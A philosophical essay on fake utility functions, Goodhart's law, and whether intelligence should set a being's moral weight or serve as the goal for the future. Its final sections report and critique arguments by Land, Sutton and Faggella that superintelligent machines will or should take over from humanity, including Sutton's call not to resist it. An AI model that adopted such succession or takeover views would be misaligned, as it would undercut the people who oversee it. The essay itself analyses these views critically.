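# Can "intelligence" or any other single value stand in for what people care about? Proxies and fake utility functions

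## Utility functions, proxies and what makes one fake

People who argue about ethics, or about what goals to give an artificial intelligence, often propose a single measure of value, such as happiness, intelligence, membership of the human species, or belonging to one's own family or nation. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described what he called *fake utility functions*. A fake utility function is a short principle that someone offers as the whole of what they value, but would reject if they saw what maximising it brings about. The idea borrows from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and from economics, where officials learned that a statistic can stop being informative once they try to steer it.

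### Ends, means and stand-ins

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that higher numbers mark outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky works through a small case in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). A woman has pneumonia, and her brother must decide whether to give her penicillin. Suppose he cares about one thing here, so "she lives" gets a 1 and "she dies" gets a 0. With the drug she has a 90% chance of living, and without it 30%. The *expected utility* of an action is the utility of each outcome times its probability, all added up:

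- giving penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- withholding it: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

So he gives her the drug. Penicillin itself has no number anywhere in the utility function. Its whole importance comes from the probabilities.

He values her survival for itself, so it is a *terminal value*. Penicillin has *instrumental value* because he wants it as a means to her survival. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to her, but his utility function would not change. People handle this distinction well in daily life. Someone who pockets the car keys to go and buy chocolate takes them out again on hearing that the shop has none left. People handle the distinction worse in argument, partly because English uses the verb "want" for both kinds of value. "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" can feel like the same sort of belief, even to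 someone who wants to ban guns only to save lives.

A *proxy* is something people measure or pursue in place of what they really value, because the two usually go together. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by how many papers they publish. The papers don't have to cause good research for the count to be useful. It is enough that good researchers tend to publish more. (Whether they still do once promotion hangs on the count is another matter, and the subject of Goodhart's law, below.)

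All this is an idealisation. The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a short reference entry, warns that nobody knows how far the concept applies to living creatures. A reader of Yudkowsky's essays also objects that an agent which maximises a fixed utility function will never knowingly change it, whereas people do change their minds about what matters. Both worries seem fair, but the formalism still has one use, which is to take a stated principle literally. If someone says that only B matters, their utility function has a single term, and anyone can ask which outcomes would score highest on it.

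### One great principle

*Fake Utility Functions* (2007) opens with people who believe they have discovered the "One Great Moral Principle" from which all other values follow. Yudkowsky thinks he meets more of them than most people do, because he works on what goals to give a machine far more intelligent than any human. People keep proposing a very simple goal that they assure him would make everything turn out fine. He attributes this partly to haste, since people are tempted to answer a very hard problem before discussing it. He also blames his own early terminology. He had used "supergoal" for whatever criterion an agent steers by, meaning only the parent of its other goals, but some readers took the word as an invitation to find the most super goal of all. Enthusiasm then leads people to credit each good thing to their principle, which makes the principle look better and increases their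 enthusiasm.

His example is someone who proposes complexity. When asked what would happen to a mother's love for her daughter, this person answers that a machine whose goal is complexity will encourage the relationship between parent and child because it is so complicated.

Yudkowsky finds two things wrong with this. First, a machine that was really searching for complexity would find one complicated thing and then check whether anything else was more complicated. The proponent stopped at the first one because it was the answer they wanted. Second, the proponent's reasoning is backwards. Someone who valued complexity above all would defend maternal love by pointing to the complexity it adds, and would give it up if a simpler relationship led to something more complex elsewhere. The proponent instead recommends complexity because it leads to maternal love, which is a reason to want complexity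 only if one already wants the love.

Justifying a value from a principle is different from deriving it. Someone deriving a value starts with the principle, considers everything that might serve it, and accepts whatever serves it best, even if they dislike the result. People who justify a value start with something they already like and look for a way to connect it to the principle, which is nearly always possible with a little ingenuity. *Fake Justification* (2007), written a month earlier, gives the example of a friend who buys a gem-studded laptop for $1 million and defends the purchase as a way to help people who have no laptop. The friend argues that it creates jobs, the workers spend their wages, and eventually many more people can afford a computer. That may be true, but the same money would buy 5,000 cheap laptops to give away directly, and the friend never looked for better ways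 to help.

### Looking for a better strategy

Yudkowsky's entry *Complexity of value* in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, suggests a general test. If someone claims that A matters only as a means to B, we can look for a strategy C that yields more B without A. If the person rejects C, then B was not all they valued.

Mathematicians commonly measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a thing (its *Kolmogorov complexity*). Random noise scores highest on this measure, because it has no pattern for a shorter program to exploit. Strategy C, which maximises complexity, is therefore to replace the mothers and daughters with static. Presumably nobody who praised complexity wants this. They may answer that they meant the organised, interesting kind. That is a good answer, but they are then using some other standard to choose among kinds of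 complexity, and they should have stated that standard instead.

An experiment in biology shows how selection can meet a criterion in a way nobody intended. Before the mid-1960s several biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, and that groups which did this would outlast groups which did not. They saw restraint as the way a population stays small enough for its food supply. In the 1970s Michael Wade bred flour beetles in separate groups and repeatedly chose the smallest groups as parents of the next generation. According to Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), the adults began eating eggs and larvae instead of restraining their breeding. A recent ScienceBlog article on group selection confirms the cannibalism and adds that group sizes diverged within a handful of generations, so selection between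 groups did work. Beetles have no moral principles, but the experiment shows how far the best solution by some criterion can be from the one people had in mind when they proposed the criterion.

If a person rejects C, then B was not the whole of their values, but A may still not be a terminal value, since C might have damaged some third thing they care about. The rejection is evidence of what they value, but it may also be a mistake, and they can revise it. Gloor (2015) points out in *Means and Ends* that people can mistake a means for an end when the two reliably go together. Someone who has always found honesty useful may recoil from a harmless lie out of habit, then decide on reflection that the lie was acceptable. One reader of *Fake Utility Functions* recommended compressing one's own morality into as few stated values as possible and then looking at where the short version fails. This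 reader found that the original morality was often what needed to change.

One way to evade the test is to stretch B until it covers whatever anyone chooses. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who holds that people care only about their own states of mind. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she did it because of the importance she attached to that choice. But any agent that maximises expected utility picks the action it rates highest, by definition, whether it wants only its son's survival or only its own comfort. The reply describes how such agents choose, so it doesn't support the philosopher's original claim about which outcomes people want.

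The other response is to accept C. A person who looks at the maximum and sincerely wants it does not hold a fake utility function, however strange everyone else finds it. Some defenders of happiness as the sole value are in this position. Yudkowsky says such people are in trouble but will at least fail to convince anyone else, which is a prediction about how others will react and doesn't refute their view.

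### Why there might be many values

*Complexity of value* is the thesis that no short, simple rule about outcomes captures what humans value. Arbital introduces it with philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to want for their own sake: life, consciousness and health; pleasure and happiness; knowledge and wisdom; beauty and the experience of it; virtue; love, friendship and cooperation; fairness in who gets what; a balanced life; power and achievement; freedom and self-expression; peace and security; adventure and novelty; and the good opinion of others.

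The things people value often promote one another, but usually only for small changes, so these links don't justify shortening the list. Knowledge brings power, friendship brings pleasure, and a little more freedom usually makes people a little happier. Someone with only slight influence over the world might well promote happiness by promoting freedom, but with enormous influence they would have better options, such as keeping a great many brains at maximum happiness, and would no longer need to promote freedom. Similarly, if people wanted knowledge only for the satisfaction it gives, pleasant false beliefs that never conflicted with reality would do as well or better, yet many people would turn those down.

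This shows only that the obvious reductions fail, not that the list is irreducible. Arbital gives a counting argument for the stronger claim. Most strings of data have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2^8000 different strings of 1,000 bytes and only about 2^7920 of 990 bytes, so at most around one in 2^80 can shrink by even ten bytes. (Arbital puts the bound at one in 1,024, which is far too high.) If a full statement of human values ran to 1,000 bytes, the chance that a slogan could express the same content would be extremely small.

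This argument seems weak, because the odds apply to strings picked at random, and human values were not picked that way. Arbital itself holds that good reasoning about matters of fact, which looks just as miscellaneous from outside, has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Nobody could have predicted that by counting strings. The thesis needs a reason to think that values in particular are a miscellany.

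*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) uses evolution to explain why people value many things rather than one. Natural selection favours whatever raises inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves, including those it helps its relatives to leave. No ancestral animal could have had fitness as its goal, because none had the concept. Humans have had the idea of natural selection for less than two centuries, and a creature that aimed at fitness without knowing what promotes it would have done badly. Animals did well if their brains found sweet and fatty food, sex, status and the company of their children rewarding, since under ancestral conditions each of these went along with leaving descendants. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. The result is what Yudkowsky calls "a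 thousand shards of desire", and people who use contraception do not feel that they have betrayed their purpose.

Each of these desires began as something like a proxy for fitness and persisted after it stopped tracking fitness. That explains rather well why a mother doesn't need to derive her love for her daughter from a more general aim. It is less helpful for deciding which desires should survive reflection. A person could accept the whole history and still argue that only one of the shards is worth acting on, and Yudkowsky presents the point as a description of how people are. Arbital also concedes that nobody can establish the thesis for certain without first deciding what makes a value correct. The thesis covers only rules that name an outcome directly, so a short instruction to go and learn what people want might still succeed. It also differs from *fragility of value*, the claim that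 optimising for a slightly wrong version of human values loses most of what is valuable.

### Goodhart's law

If values are many and slogans are short, then a slogan is at best a proxy, and proxies have a characteristic way of failing. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a pattern in the statistics tends to break down once officials lean on it as a means of control. The popular version runs "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that the law covers at least four mechanisms, and illustrated all of them with height and basketball:

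- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. Height does help, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably lose to the best player, who is 6 ft 3.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy may lie where the usual relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11, had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
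- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: other people, with other goals, learn what the proxy is and exploit it. Hopeful players lie about their height.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law is the mildest. Suppose the measured score M equals the true value G plus random error, and G and the error each follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread. Then on average half of any score is error, so a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. This shortfall is predictable, and a candidate who scores 6 is still a better bet than one who scores 4. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this hardly deserves the name of Goodhart's law, since it is just the error one should expect from any imperfect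 measure.

Whether the effect stays that mild depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model and finds that errors on a bell curve produce only a very weak version of the law. But if enormous errors are more common than enormous true values, M and G correlate negatively among the very top scores. Past some point, a very high score is most likely the result of a very large error, and the higher the score, the less it reveals about the true value. A modest search then finds better candidates than an exhaustive one, even though nobody has cheated and the underlying relationship hasn't changed.

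Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, refine the other forms and show how easily they combine. In their example of a purely causal failure, a planner puts windmills where the wind is strong, but builds so many that they slow the wind. The cobra story from colonial India, which they call "supposed", combines this kind of failure with people's response to incentives. In the story, officials paid for dead snakes, and some people bred snakes to collect the money.

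Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that the four forms tend to appear in order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. The extremal kind can arrive with little or no warning, because weak optimisation never reaches the region where the proxy fails. So a person with ordinary powers can live by a one-line account of value for decades and never meet the outcomes that would make them drop it. Their good experience with it is weak evidence of what would happen if something much more powerful adopted it.

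### Who counts, how much, and what to maximise

People can use a stated value to answer three different questions, often in the same words. The first is who has *moral status*, meaning who matters for their own sake. The second is how much *moral weight* one being's interests have compared with another's. The third is what to maximise.

A law that gives the vote to everyone over 18 uses age as a proxy for mature judgement. This excludes some 16-year-olds who would vote more sensibly than some 40-year-olds, but the errors stay about the same size from one election to the next. The law only sorts people who already exist, and they cannot age faster in order to qualify. If votes were instead given in proportion to age, a 90-year-old would have five times the say of an 18-year-old. The same proxy would then produce larger errors, because judgement does not grow fivefold over those years and sometimes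 declines in very old age. If a government tried to maximise the average age of its citizens, one of its best policies would be to prevent all births.

Deciding who counts can also cause harm. A bad boundary can leave a being with nothing, however much it has at stake, whereas a bad weight only reduces its share. If the law gives the vote only to landowners, every tenant goes unrepresented, even though nothing is being maximised. Unlike age, land can also be acquired, so a landlord who wants more votes can sign over small plots to loyal tenants before election day. This is another example of adversarial Goodhart.

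Yudkowsky aimed his charge at principles that say what to maximise, and the search for a better strategy has the most force against those. People have since made it against principles that do other jobs, as one participant did in a 2013 forum debate about speciesism (giving a being's interests less weight solely because of its species). The charge can easily be mistaken there. For example, a government could raise the average age by preventing all births, which is a decisive objection to maximising average age but not an objection to a voting age of 18.

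## Intelligence as the measure of how much a being matters

In 2012 the philosopher William MacAskill posted *Giving what we can, 80,000 hours, and meta-charity* on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The post recommended charities that help people give better. In the comments, readers discussed how much an animal's suffering counts compared with a person's, and one called intelligence "a good rule of thumb". When someone asked why, the reader ranked a bug, a chicken, a cat, an ape and a human from lowest to highest, and said they would kill any of the first four to save the next one up. They inferred that the part of them responsible for morality must be using a standard roughly equivalent to intelligence.

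Five creatures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Body weight puts them in the same order, if the ape is a chimpanzee, and so do lifespan, brain size, and how recently each creature shared an ancestor with humans. Other cases would distinguish between these rules. An elephant is far heavier than a human and has a brain nearly four times as large, but the commenter would presumably still save the human, which would rule out weight and brain size. An octopus is more intelligent than most animals but no more closely related to humans than a beetle is, so a choice between an octopus and a sheep would test intelligence against kinship.

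The order also doesn't show how much more one being matters than another. Someone who thinks a human is worth two apes and someone who thinks a human is worth a million apes will give the same four answers. All four choices are about killing, whereas the readers had been arguing about suffering. Later in the thread, the commenter said that what really moved them was the mental image of killing a man to save some cockroaches, which is a strong intuition but hardly a measurement of intelligence.

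### What intelligence might stand in for

A rule of thumb is a proxy, and the discussion in the thread became confused over what this one stood for, because the commenter had been using "conscious" to mean "intelligent", while their opponent took it to mean "able to feel". The opponent thought they were much more intelligent than their dog, but saw no sign that the dog experienced the world less vividly.

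People who use intelligence to measure how much a being matters probably most often have depth of experience in mind, on the idea that cleverer animals may feel more. But abstract thought breaks down during some of the most intense human experiences, such as raw agony, blind panic and orgasm, as one reader of a later LessWrong essay pointed out. Solving an equation produces little feeling by comparison. The brain structures that produce the intense feelings are also evolutionarily old and shared with other vertebrates. This evidence is suggestive at best, and animals with bigger brains may still feel more for some other reason. Intelligence may also exist without feeling. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but hardly anyone thinks it minded losing their earlier match.

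Intelligence may instead stand in for having plans that death would cut short, or for self-awareness, in the sense of understanding that one exists over time. It may stand in for the ability to reciprocate. One reader proposed restraint only towards beings that can harm us, can choose not to, and can agree not to if we leave them alone. Meeting that test takes some intelligence, but a brilliant hermit with no power over anyone would fail it. Intelligence may also stand in for likeness to us, since the animals people think of as clever are often those whose faces and habits they can read.

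These candidates imply different weights. A person who cares about intelligence because they think clever animals feel more should stop using it wherever there is better evidence of feeling. A person who cares about plans has a reason to treat some deaths as worse than others, but would need a further reason to think that a planner's toothache is worse than anyone else's.

### The argument from species overlap

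Lukas Gloor's *Arguments Against Speciesism* (2013) lists the features people most often give when they explain why humans matter morally:

- A: the capacity for moral reasoning
- B: the ability to reciprocate
- C: human-like intelligence
- D: self-awareness
- E: preferences and plans about the future
- E′: preferences or interests of any kind
- F: sentience, the capacity for felt experience, including pleasure and suffering
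- G: being alive, or biological complexity
- H: whatever the person judging cares about or feels loyal to

He then uses the list in what he calls the *argument from species overlap*, better known as the argument from marginal cases. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose the feature that makes it wrong to torture a human being.
2. If the feature is one of A to E, newborn infants and people with late-stage dementia lack it, or have no more of it than a pig has.
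3. If the feature is E′, F or G, they do have it, but so do pigs.
4. So none of these features gives the infant a stronger claim than the pig.
5. Anyone who still favours the infant is relying on species alone, or on H.

Gloor rejects H as a basis for moral concern because it would permit genocide wherever the killers felt no sympathy for the victims. He thinks species alone is as arbitrary a basis as race. He concludes that equal suffering matters equally, whoever suffers it. He allows less weight for animals that may not feel anything and, after a reader's objection, also for animals that may feel less intensely.

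Combining the features doesn't help. If moral weight is a sum of A to G, an infant who scores no higher than a pig on each feature will score no higher on the total, even if intelligence is the largest term. The infant would probably score lower on intelligence alone, since an adult pig can solve problems that a newborn can't.

This seems to me to succeed as a consistency argument against intelligence as the sole measure, but it doesn't settle which belief to give up. A person can decide that the pig matters more than they thought or that the infant matters less, and some people choose the second. A LessWrong commenter on *The argument from marginal cases* thinks infants probably have no moral value in themselves, and opposes killing them partly to be on the safe side. A reader of Gloor's essay accepts that infants and animals can suffer, but thinks suffering matters morally only when it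 comes with some combination of intelligence, self-awareness and preferences, and admits to not fully understanding which combination.

Gloor has two replies. The first is that people seem much readier to deny that torturing babies is wrong in itself when the subject is the steak they plan to have for dinner. This may well be true of many people, but it only concerns their motives. The second is that the science of consciousness is too unsettled for anyone to be certain of such a view, and that even a modest chance of being wrong matters a great deal when there are so many animals.

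Most people would rather not lower the infant's moral standing, and they usually defend it by appealing to potential. The infant will grow into an adult human, while the piglet will only become a pig. Gloor answers that cognitive enhancement might one day give a pig the same prospects, and that an appeal to potential would also rule out abortion and research on embryos. The point about enhancement is rather weak, since an infant needs only food and care to become a thinking adult, while the pig needs a technology that nobody has. Many people would also accept the consequences for abortion and embryo research. A harder case for them is a child with a genetic disorder who will die before the age of three. Parents and doctors don't treat such a child's pain as less important because the child won't grow up.

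Another response is to weight each individual by the average intelligence of its group, so that every human gets the weight of a typical human. Gloor imagines a pig born with a mutation that lets her talk and think like a child. Under this rule, she would get the weight of a typical pig, and nobody would have to let her live unharmed. Anyone who finds this absurd apparently cares about the individual's mind rather than the group's average.

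### Lowering someone's intelligence before hurting them

Infants differ from adults in many ways besides intelligence, so Gloor also gives a case that changes only intelligence. A scientist is going to operate on your brain to lower your intelligence temporarily, and then torture you. Gloor says he would fear the torture and want to avoid it no less than if his intelligence were going to stay the same.

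One reader replied that they would be very glad if the operation also stopped them forming long-term memories. Gloor said he would be too, but proposed a fairer comparison, in which the scientist either tortures you while you are stupid and you remember nothing, or tortures you with your mind intact and then erases the memory. If intelligence made pain worse, the first option should be clearly preferable, but it doesn't seem to be.

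Others pointed out that people choose anaesthesia before surgery, and that many drugs that dull the mind are popular with people in distress. These are poor counterexamples because such drugs work largely by dulling the pain or distress, while in Gloor's case the pain stays as strong as before.

I would not rest the whole argument on this case. The person on the table is still you, with your memories and your prospects of recovery, and fear for oneself is a poor guide to how much one being counts against another. The case is good evidence that intelligence doesn't make a given pain worse for the one who feels it. Someone could grant this and still hold, as some philosophers do, that the same pain matters more morally when it happens to a being of a higher kind.

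### A mind a thousand times more intelligent

If a being's moral weight is proportional to its intelligence, a mind a thousand times more intelligent than a typical adult matters a thousand times as much. If that mind can have headaches, an hour's headache for it is as bad as an hour's headache for each of a thousand typical adults. If there is only enough medicine to treat either the mind or 999 of those adults, the mind should get it. The same rule applies among humans, so someone 20% more intelligent than their neighbour counts for 20% more.

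It isn't clear what "a thousand times" as intelligent means. IQ measures how far a person is from the average, so an IQ of 200 is not twice an IQ of 100, and there is no agreed scale of intelligence with a true zero. A defender could therefore choose a scale on which weight rises more slowly than intelligence. If every tenfold increase adds the weight of one more person, the great mind counts for only four people. But the same rule gives zero weight to anything with a tenth of human intelligence, and negative weight to anything with less. A defender could also cap the scale at the human level, but would then have to explain why more intelligence adds weight from shrimps up to people and not beyond.

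Valuing beings by their intelligence also causes trouble at the low end of the scale. *A Series Of Unprincipled Exceptions* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, observes that most people tie an animal's value to its complexity and intelligence, and expect animal welfare to come out as one moderately important cause among many. The essay argues that it is hard to find weights that give this result. Even if one human is worth a thousand chickens, it argues, the suffering of chickens is probably within a factor of ten of all human suffering. A reader of Gloor's essay put the world's chickens at 24 billion, which at that rate equals 24 million people, or about one for every 300 humans alive in 2015. The factor-of-ten claim therefore holds only if the average chicken suffers at least thirty times as much as the average person. That could be true, given how farms keep chickens and that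 most people are not in much pain most of the time.

The LessWrong commenter accepted part of what the proportional rule implies. They said that torturing a person with a severe intellectual disability would be somewhat less bad than torturing an average person, but that they tried not to draw such distinctions between humans because doing so lets in "all sorts of nasty biases". The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan writes in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that he finds the possibility of beings with a higher moral status than ours humbling but not unacceptable. He doesn't make status proportional to intelligence, so he can accept such beings without accepting that one of them outweighs a thousand people.

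### Kagan's graded view

Kagan's essay summarises his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, which contains the most careful defence of what he calls *hierarchy*, the idea that some beings count for more than others. The rival view, *unitarianism*, gives the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. A unitarian can still save a human before a mouse, because the human usually has more to lose. Kagan claims that even a harm of the same size matters more if it happens to a person than to an animal. One simple formula multiplies the wellbeing at stake by the individual's status. If a person has a status of 1 and a dog has 0.4 (the numbers are only for illustration), a harm of 10 units counts as 10 for the person and 4 for the dog.

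Kagan's basic argument is that the features that make a being matter come in degrees, and that we should expect a being with more of them to matter more unless there is some special explanation why not. Another argument concerns fairness. Many people think that help should go first to those who are worst off. Even a contented mouse has a much poorer life than most struggling humans, so it seems that a unitarian who accepts this principle must put mice first. Kagan finds that absurd and concludes that a mouse's claim to a fair share must be weaker than a human's.

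Kagan gives problem-solving ability no special place in his account of moral status. Jeff Sebo (2019), in *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan*, lists Kagan's four bases for status: the capacity for wellbeing, the capacity for agency (setting and pursuing goals), the capacities a being may have in future, and those it could have had. Kagan calls the last of these *modal* status and uses it to answer the species overlap argument. An adult who suffered brain damage before birth could easily have been a person in his sense, a being with advanced agency, while a dog could not. So the human gets a higher status than a dog with the same abilities, though still a lower one than other humans. Kagan admits that most people will find this hard to accept, but he holds the view because the alternatives seem worse to him.

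Ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, which could give some of them a slightly higher status than others. Kagan answers that moral rules have to suit the limited creatures who follow them. People cannot reliably sort one another into dozens of grades, so workable rules would have perhaps six, with all ordinary adults in one. He tentatively ranks animals, with great apes and dolphins near the top, then dogs and pigs, then cows and rabbits, then most birds and fish, and finally insects. People would place an animal by its species and make exceptions for unmistakable cases, such as a golden retriever that starts writing poetry. Species would then serve as a proxy for capacities, much as age does in voting rules. Kagan also insists that his view does not excuse anything that happens on farms, and calls the present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

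### What Kagan's critics reply

The case for hierarchy relies heavily on intuitions about examples, and critics have challenged those examples. Kagan asks readers to compare a human and a mouse with equally painful toothaches, and thinks it more important to help the human. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees, but for a different reason. A toothache stops people from working, learning and enjoying their friends, so the human loses more than the mouse does, and a unitarian can count that loss. Lloyd suggests a case that avoids this difference, in which a human and a dog each stub a toe. Neither was doing anything in particular, the pain is the same, and both forget it immediately. He thinks the two pains matter equally, and he would prevent the dog's if it were slightly worse. He concedes that a hierarchy theorist could reply that status matters only for larger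 harms.

Sebo distrusts intuitions about how much animals matter because people underestimate what animals can feel, favour their own species, and know that taking animals more seriously would force them to change how they live. Kagan could correct for this by rounding an animal's importance upwards, but people would decide how far to round using the same biased intuitions. The philosopher Michael Huemer and the economist Bryan Caplan had also disagreed about such intuitions in a debate on Econlib (2016). Caplan appealed to the fact that people kill insects without worrying about it. Huemer doubted that insects feel pain as cows do, and thought it far from obvious that killing them would be acceptable if they did. He allowed that people may commonly believe wellbeing matters much more in creatures of human intelligence, but he did not find this self-evident, so he thought bias was the better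 explanation for the belief.

The bias argument gives a reason to trust these intuitions less, but people's sense that all pain matters equally is also an intuition and could itself be distorted. Lloyd's toe-stubbing case is more useful because it offers a way to check whether the extra weight remains when the stakes are equal.

Lloyd's main objection is a dilemma for anyone who ranks humans above animals. If status depends on the abilities an individual actually has, some humans with severe cognitive impairments will rank with dogs, which he considers unacceptable. If it depends on something else, such as the abilities they could have had, it is hard to see why that should affect how much they matter now. Kagan's modal status is meant to avoid the first problem, but Lloyd thinks it runs into the second. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review essay in the *Journal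 of Moral Philosophy*, disputes other parts of the case. It argues that moral standing does not ultimately rest on agency, and that giving everyone equal status would not demand too much of people.

### Korsgaard on subtracting capacities

Kagan and Gloor disagree about nearly everything here, but both compare beings by listing what they can do. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2022), in *Precis of fellow creatures*, thinks this is a mistake. For her, an infant is a human being at an early stage of life, not a kind of being that happens to lack reason. Someone with dementia should function rationally and cannot, whereas a dog functions perfectly well without reasoning as humans do. In her words, an object is "a functional unity, not a collection of properties", so taking the reason out of a human doesn't leave something like a dog. In the account she gives alongside her *Reply to MacLean,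 Schapiro, and Wallace*, moral standing belongs to the subject of a whole life and not to that subject at a particular moment.

This is a good objection to measuring moral weight by a test score. If moral standing belongs to the subject of a whole life, a person doesn't gain it while growing up and lose it with dementia. The objection is less effective as a defence of human priority, and Korsgaard doesn't use it that way, since she believes animals have moral standing too. Defenders of the overlap argument can also ask why a being's way of functioning should affect how much it matters. One of them imagines a child raised in the wild who would flourish best there, as a wild animal does, yet nobody would conclude that people may hunt the child.

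Korsgaard has her own explanation of why people would usually save a human first. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she says that some animals have a more unified self than others, so things may go both better and worse for them. They have more at stake, but she calls it absurd to think that they are more important. She and Kagan will make the same choice in many real cases, but they disagree when the stakes are equal, as with the two stubbed toes.

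### Killing and causing pain

Intelligence is more plausibly relevant to whether killing a being is wrong than to whether its suffering matters, so Gloor sets killing aside. He thinks self-awareness and plans for the future are plausible grounds for thinking it wrong to kill a being, and mentions that Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularized the word "speciesism", takes a similar view about future-directed preferences. But he sees no connection between any of the features A to E and whether suffering matters. Someone planning to finish a novel loses more by dying painlessly than a hen does, but that plan has little to do with how much a broken leg would hurt either of them.

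Plans can't be the only reason killing is wrong. One reader of Gloor's essay said that killing a person painlessly is wrong, whether they are asleep or awake, because they would miss the rest of a life they enjoy. A dog can enjoy its life without planning any of it. On this account, a dog's death is a loss, and a human's is usually a larger one because there is more in the life to miss.

Many people also think that humans have rights that outweigh the total good an act would do. Lloyd gives the example of organ transplants. Most people would not allow a surgeon to kill one healthy human to save five others, but many would allow a vet to kill one healthy rabbit to save five rabbits. Philosophers often explain the difference by saying that a right not to be killed protects autonomy, the ability to form and follow a plan for one's own life. Autonomy gives us a far better reason to care about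 mental sophistication when judging killing than any we have when judging pain. Kagan adds that if a fish had the same right as a human, it would be wrong to kill the fish even to save a human life.

The overlap argument also applies here, because some humans will never be autonomous. If autonomy or intelligence were the only morally relevant difference between humans and rabbits, it would be permissible for a surgeon to kill one of these humans to save several others whenever a vet may do the same to a rabbit. *Our Fellow Creatures*, a paper on the ethics of killing, reports that most people vehemently reject this, whatever abilities the human lacks, and that many defend their view by saying that being human confers moral status in itself.

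## Intelligence as the goal for the future

Someone can want to maximise intelligence in the future, as some people want to maximise happiness. They can hold this view and still think that a clever being matters no more than a dull one. A few prominent people in philosophy and computer science hold views of this kind, though most of them also want something else.

### Land, Sutton and Faggella

The British philosopher Nick Land comes closest to making intelligence the only value. On his blog in the 2010s, he argued that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete a mind that uses it for anything else, and he treated movement in that direction as good in itself. His main target was the *orthogonality thesis*, named in 2012 by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The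 usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine far more intelligent than any human that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's description of the thesis as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that values stand outside a mind's thinking and direct it. Land replies that no mind thinks unless it wants to think, and that a mind that wants this enough will not keep making paperclips as its goal.

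Land starts from an argument his opponents accept. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire computing power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found this argument compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to make it mathematical. All three treat computing power as a means. Land says that nature has only ever produced ends by exaggerating means, and he expects the most useful means to become the final end. Yudkowsky gives a similar account of human desires, but says evolution left people with a thousand ends instead of one.

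Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gives a different kind of argument. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for machines to take over the leading role and not to resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that this will happen because nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around tend to gain resources and power over time. These are all predictions, and someone who dreaded the outcome could accept all four. Sutton shows his own attitude when he says that people may choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them. But parents' pride usually depends on what their children are like, and few would be proud of a brilliant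 child who poisoned people. His view therefore seems to need some standard beyond intelligence, and he leaves that standard fairly open.

Daniel Faggella, an American writer and the founder of the AI research firm Emerj, wants people to build a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future. By his standard, the successor must be conscious and must keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. An enormously intelligent machine that felt nothing would not meet it, so intelligence is not Faggella's only value.

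### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, restates Land's case in terms closer to those his opponents use. It divides the orthogonality thesis into a logical claim and an empirical one. The logical claim is that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and the essay accepts it. The empirical claim is that a goal like this would plausibly survive real training, self-modification and competition. The essay rejects that, roughly as follows:

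1. A goal depends on concepts, and a mind's concepts change as it learns. "Paperclip" is clear enough for ordering a box of them, but a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics has to keep working out which arrangements of matter count.
2. This translation costs effort. So does holding on to the goal after discovering that it was an accident of training, and turning down every redesign that would weaken it.
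3. A rival that wants greater capability for its own sake avoids these costs, because everything it learns bears directly on what it wants.
4. Where such agents compete for long enough, the rival wins.

The third step is probably the weakest. "Intelligence" is a concept too, so a mind that wants more of it must also keep deciding what counts as more. This may be easier than keeping track of paperclips, but the essay doesn't show that it is.

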